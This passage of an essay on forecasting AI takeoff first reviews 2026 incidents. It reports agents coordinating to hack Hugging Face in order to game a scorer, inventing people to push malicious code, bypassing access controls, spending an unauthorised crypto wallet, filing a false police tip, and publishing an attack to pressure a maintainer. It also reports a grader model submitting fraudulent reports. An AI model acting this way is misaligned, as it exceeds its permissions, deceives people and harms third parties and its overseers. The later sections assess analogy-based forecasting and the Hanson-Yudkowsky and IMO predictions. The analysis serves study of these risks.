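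These numbers also call for caution, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one other model. By their statistical method, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 16%. The scenario also told the agent that it had already objected, so its motive came partly from the script. But the agent acted on a moral concern, not to complete its assigned task or avoid its own shutdown. This suggests that a trained model can have reasons for disobeying that appear in neither Omohundro's argument nor Zador and LeCun's.

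### The incidents of 2026

By the time of that follow-up, a real agent had already tried to pressure someone. Lynch and colleagues report that a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used free software library, rejected a change that an OpenClaw agent had proposed. The agent then published an attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Much larger incidents followed in July.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity problems, and each agent was supposed to work alone. By mistake, some of the problems were impossible. Some agents found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

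Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the agents' motives for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score on problems they could not solve. The agents' written reasoning shows that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined it because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents.

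The agents did not behave as someone expecting a survival instinct would predict. Several ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts, and some crashed or ended their own runs, to provide information to the group. Other agents had recruited them, often choosing ones with little of their budget left. Zador and LeCun look right on this point, but the agents attacked another company even though they did not put their own survival first.

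Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. AISI stopped the test within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

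Its figures make it possible to compare the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the 21% is weak evidence about the models that the public can use. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of the test environment, since they already had an outside connection.

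Companies have disclosed many more cases since. In July, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during tests, PBS reported. By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents between January and 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In the latest, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three more cases on 9 October. Its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in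 a state website to avoid paying for data.

The security company Manifold had counted 59 public incidents by 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from an agent's first action to the disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. Nobody can turn the count into a rate without knowing how many agents were running and how many incidents went unnoticed. The disclosure delay explains why the public experienced a sudden wave of incidents. Three of the four incidents that OpenAI added in October happened in June, but the company didn't notice them until August or September.

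### Two readings of the incidents

Many engineers explain these cases entirely by the tasks the systems were given and the poor limits set on them. Paul Cragg, the technology chief of the security firm NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that such a system optimises for completing its task and doesn't reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted. On this view, people gave the agents impossible problems, left internet access open and didn't monitor them, and the agents responded to obstacles as they had been trained to.

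Much of the evidence supports this. AISI concluded that its agents acted this way to solve the problem it had given them. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In OpenAI's test too, agents with impossible problems usually started the search for ways to cheat.

Cragg's explanation works less well for agents that evidently recognised the limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were out of bounds. In the cryptocurrency case, the model considered in its written reasoning whether it had permission, then argued that the money was "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model, but it is hard to explain these records as simple ignorance of the rules.

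Bad boundaries can't fully explain the results of AISI's test either, because some agents broke the limits even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the problem properly. Mythos 5 did this much more often than the other models, so the model mattered as well as the setting. It may only have been more capable, and the weaker models might have done the same if they had known how.

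Training could explain such a tendency without any awakening. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's agents had probably been rewarded for cheating in earlier training runs. If the scoring program fails to detect a cheat and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital data case, the automatic grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the problem. Bengio's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published the training records that would confirm it. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. The August investigation couldn't settle this because it didn't cover the earlier incidents during training.

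People who are more worried about these incidents agree that nothing woke up, but they don't find that reassuring. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, and together they did things that the investigators think no single agent of similar ability could have done. In AISI's test, people stopped the worst attempts by being careful, but in several cases only narrowly, according to AISI. More capable agents could do serious harm in the same way while only trying to finish a job.

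Nearly all of this happened in tests, often with safeguards switched off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour elsewhere. That is a fair reason to doubt that the behaviour is common. But people read agents' records most closely in tests, so they could miss similar behaviour elsewhere, and the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer was not in a test.

The two explanations rest on mostly the same facts but imply different remedies. If bad boundaries were the whole cause, giving models solvable problems and tightening their access would end the incidents. If training has also produced a tendency to get around obstacles, that tendency will carry over to every setting where a boundary has a gap. OpenAI has acted on both possibilities by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation and by improving how it grades them.

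People can also take back autonomy they have granted. In November, Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reported that several American banks were limiting how long their own agents may work, which systems they can reach and what credentials they hold. Some were preparing backup plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down. No bank had suffered such an incident. With these limits, the banks lose some of the speed for which they adopted agents, and a bank that loosens the limits will regain it.

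## How well have forecasts by analogy done?

People forecast what AI will do by comparing it with toasters, apes and uranium. It is too early to check most of those forecasts, but researchers have tested how well experts predict other events by analogy, and enough time has passed to check some older forecasts about AI.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that people usually stop looking once they find one past case that supports what they already expect. Their example is an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site with the British port of Milford Haven. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

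### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong's remedy separates recalling past cases from making the forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
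4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and notes which outcome on the list is closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

In one test, a telecommunications company made a hostile bid for another. A sample questionnaire lists a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so the rule predicts the same outcome for the telecommunications bid.

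They tried the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a sit-in by artists and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. For comparison, 66 experts made 106 forecasts without the method.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| guessing at random | 28% |
| experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
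| structured analogies, all 97 forecasts | 46% |
| structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 38% |
| structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The method reduced the share of wrong forecasts by about a fifth, from 68% to 54%. It did better than unaided judgement on seven of the eight conflicts, though the margin on the takeover bid was small, with one correct forecast out of 12 compared with none out of eight.

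Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts who recalled several cases may also have known more or tried harder than those who recalled one. So the results don't prove that making someone think of a second analogy would improve their forecast, although doing so would at least make it harder to stop at the first convenient one.

The experts were better at finding analogies than at using them. In 22 instances, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the cases the expert had listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same lists, was right 45% of the time. More elaborate rules that combined all of an expert's cases were right 39% or 40% of the time, which was worse than following the most similar case. This suggests that averaging over many loose comparisons can make forecasts less accurate.

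Green and Armstrong's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004) compares 106 expert forecasts of the same conflicts with 169 by novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. High-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time, against 41% for low-confidence ones, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Acting out the roles of the two sides seems to work better than using analogies. Errors fell by 47% when people did this, according to the same article.

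Results from other fields are mixed. In a 1993 study, a procedure for predicting sales from similar past promotions did no better than an experienced buyer. In 1994 the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish within their own estimate. In a later test, a simplified version of structured analogies helped 55 people with some expertise predict more accurately whether a very large construction project would meet its objectives. Reference classes have also helped planners of such projects, though not enough for Edinburgh's tram.

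All these forecasters had past cases of roughly the right kind, and someone could list the possible outcomes in advance. Forecasters of an AI takeoff have neither advantage. Nobody has direct experience of the evolution of the human brain, and in Green and Armstrong's study, forecasts were right 37% of the time when experts knew the cases only at second hand, compared with 49% when the cases were closer to their own lives. A list of possible outcomes could also leave out the one that happens. The experiments therefore support listing several analogies and applying a fixed rule, but we can't use the 46% to estimate how often forecasts of takeoff will be right.

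### Sixty years of predictions about AI

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Stuart Armstrong (not the J. Scott Armstrong who worked with Green), Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) looked at how well people had predicted AI. They sorted predictions into dates, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. They also distinguished six methods: causal models, trends extended without a known cause, the outside view, philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Analogies mostly fall under the outside view, and they note that people rarely explain why their examples belong together.

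To assess a prediction, they restated it as a claim that could turn out to be false and looked for its unstated assumptions. They then checked it against any available evidence and asked whether experts tend to do well at that kind of task. Experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and predicting the arrival of AI involves neither repetition nor quick feedback.

The study introduces an extra check for patterns drawn from history, which is whether the pattern would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilisation continued. Hanson's series of growth revolutions does worse. Farming might have begun much later in a different climate, and industry might have begun much later without large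 coal reserves in Europe. The check helps expose assumptions, but it relies on the checker's judgement of what could have happened, and the study doesn't show that predictions which pass it come true more often.

Predictions of when AI would arrive have done poorly. Of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 included an arrival date. Even excluding dates after 2100, these dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, and more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

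The study also reports that experts' dates looked no different from other people's, but this finding came from a mistake in an earlier paper by Armstrong and Sotala. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that nobody was classified as an expert in their public data. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, but their predictions look different. Sotala (2016), in his own *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace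 could find the mistake only because the data were public.

In the study's two most interesting cases, one forecast turned out worse than it looked and the other turned out better. In 1955 four leading scientists proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College and expected significant progress on making machines use language and form abstractions. They knew computers as well as anyone and had divided the problem sensibly, but the work took far longer than a summer. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy. He predicted that early successes would give way to disappointment and that the programs of the time would fail to handle ambiguous language. He was largely right, and for the right reasons. But he also concluded that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent digital machines, and present-day language models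 run on digital computers. Like Rutherford's reasoning about protons, his analogy worked for the methods he had examined but failed when he extended it to methods nobody had tried.

The researchers split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged in random order. About 42% of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", which is impressive for a ten-year forecast with many specific claims. Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 predictions (94%) as correct in one of his own reviews and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another. These scores are so much higher than the volunteers' that other people should judge even a good forecaster's predictions.

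The study also examines the argument that AI systems will seek to protect themselves and gain resources. It finds it nearly certain that they *could* do so, but the claim that they very probably *will* needs further assumptions. The agents that ended their own runs during the attack on Hugging Face are evidence for treating the two claims separately.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky began a long argument, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), about whether one AI project could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. They called such an event "foom", by which Yudkowsky meant one AI improving itself over weeks or hours until it is far more intelligent than anything else.

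Hanson drew on farming and industry, which had sped up whole economies without any single farm or factory taking over the world. He expected machine intelligence to speed up growth again, with many AI systems and companies improving one another. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, in which he thought the brain's "algorithms" had mattered more than its size. He therefore thought a small project with the right algorithms might need very little hardware. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's.

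*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades the forecasts they made along the way by asking whose readers the following 15 years would have surprised more:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc, the hand-built collection of facts, a promising route to AI? | yes | no | Yudkowsky |
| Will scanned copies of human brains come before other AI? | slightly more likely than not | no | Yudkowsky, by a little |
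| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | yes | no | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | yes | mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or algorithms? | computing power and content | algorithms | Hanson |

Deep learning grew out of neural networks, an old idea that became far more powerful once researchers ran it on much more hardware. The same basic design, the transformer, now works for text, speech and images, and engineers can reuse parts of one network in another. The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better, but that weighting the questions differently could produce a near tie or put Hanson well ahead.

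The score is less certain than it looks in the table. A reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that it interprets Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. Hanson also made a serious mistake in addition to the one about Cyc. He expected AI to be able to use Cyc's facts well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, as language models do. Yudkowsky maintains that he did better than Hanson.

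It is more useful to ask which arguments led to good forecasts. Hanson expected AI designs to become more alike because he had looked at how other technologies developed. Cars and office machines also began in many different forms, then converged as people found out what worked and shared standards became valuable. This analogy did well, and it had many source cases and a clear cause. By contrast, his confidence in Cyc relied heavily on the lesson its founder had drawn from one earlier program. Yudkowsky's view of computing power relied partly on a single case, the human brain, and nobody understood the brain well enough to say how much its size had mattered.

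None of the five questions tests the main disagreement. As Hanson would expect, no project has left all its competitors behind, but Yudkowsky expected that to happen only when AI could improve itself with little help. The ease of sharing improvements also doesn't guarantee that companies will share them. Leading developers keep the weights of their best models secret, so an improvement could stay within one company for commercial reasons even though other systems could use it.

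### A gold medal in mathematics

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2021, they looked for something to bet on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano puts the chance of an AI winning gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and reports Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Christiano puts the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at only 4%.

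In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky won, and Christiano confirmed the result on the prediction market tracking the question.

A simple formula shows how much the result should count:

change in odds = probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to what happened

Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the medal favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 16 ÷ 8, or 2. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, moving from 50% to 67%. No gold medal would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. Yudkowsky would need seven wins like this in a row to reach odds of more than 100 to 1.

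Even the factor of two overstates the evidence, because it treats the bet as a fair test of their whole views. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was hardly any trend to extend, and little investment had gone into getting computers to prove theorems, so the bet was weak evidence about progress in crowded, well-funded fields. He added that readers would be reasonable not to change their minds much. One commenter guessed 30% without any theory of takeoff and was more accurate than both of them.

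Christiano wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his views, saying that he might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. This was more valuable than choosing a number, because someone who does it can't later claim to have expected the result all along.

Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, wanted to count only systems built before the 2025 contest. This difference in wording could have decided the bet if the first success had come in the autumn, after the contest.

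His claim about the hardest problem depended even more on a definition. He had said that the hardest problem would normally be problem 6, but would be problem 3 if problem 3 was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and problem 6 was in algebra. That exception applied in 2024, so problem 3 counted. Google's systems solved problem 6 that year, which very few contestants managed, but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted again, and neither company's system solved it. If he hadn't fixed the rule in advance, the two sides could still be arguing about whether the 4% forecast had failed.

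### Stating an analogy so that others can score it

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who compares AI takeoff with a past event:

1. Write down the analogy and at least one serious rival before looking for results. This guards against stopping at the first convenient case.
2. Turn the analogy into a prediction about something people can observe, and say what observation would count against it. Define the terms well enough for a stranger to judge.
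3. Give the probability of the prediction coming true under each analogy. If the two probabilities are the same, the test can't distinguish between them.
4. Set a date and choose someone else to judge the result. Publish the data, so that others can find mistakes.

The table applies this method to the claim that AI ability will rise suddenly, as human ability did, and to the claim that AI will remain a tool, as earlier machines have. The probabilities are invented to show how the method works, and nobody on either side has endorsed them.

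| | "It will leap, as humans did" | "It is a tool, like earlier machines" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival analogy | aeroplanes, which improved steadily before they crossed the Atlantic | pupils who cheat when only marks count |
| Prediction | a new model scores at least 28 points above trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index | newly released agents break a stated rule in fewer than 10 of 1,000 test runs |
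| Date | end of 2028 | end of 2027 |
| Probability under the analogy | 25% | 90% |
| Probability under the rival | 3% | 30% |
| If the prediction comes true | odds shift about 8 to 1 towards the analogy | odds shift 3 to 1 towards the analogy |
| If it fails | odds shift about 1.3 to 1 towards the rival | odds shift 7 to 1 towards the rival |

The 28-point jump that would count as a leap equals two years of progress at the recent rate, or about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. The index is a better test than a single benchmark because both analogies allow for a jump on one narrow measure. If no model comes close by 2028, that will be only weak evidence against a leap, because its supporters gave it only a 25% chance by then. Someone who expects a leap but won't say when, or who gives every period a low probability, has little risk of being proved wrong. If supporters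 made several dated predictions, with the probability rising over time, a long run of steady progress would be stronger evidence against a leap.

Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a harder version of this problem when they discussed betting on economic growth. If takeoff were fast enough to prove Yudkowsky right, he might have almost no time to collect his winnings. A useful prediction must therefore be about something that would happen well before the feared outcome, and both sides must agree that it is evidence about that outcome.

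The prediction about tools is easier to test. The tests should use solvable tasks, clear rules and several different testers, since impossible problems and faulty instructions could explain some of the rule-breaking in 2026. They should also use models released after the forecast, because forecasters already know how earlier ones behaved. A sceptic who puts 90% on the result would lose credibility if wrong, as would anyone who expects agents to cheat. If the agents pass, testers would still need to check whether the agents had recognised that they were being tested, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did.
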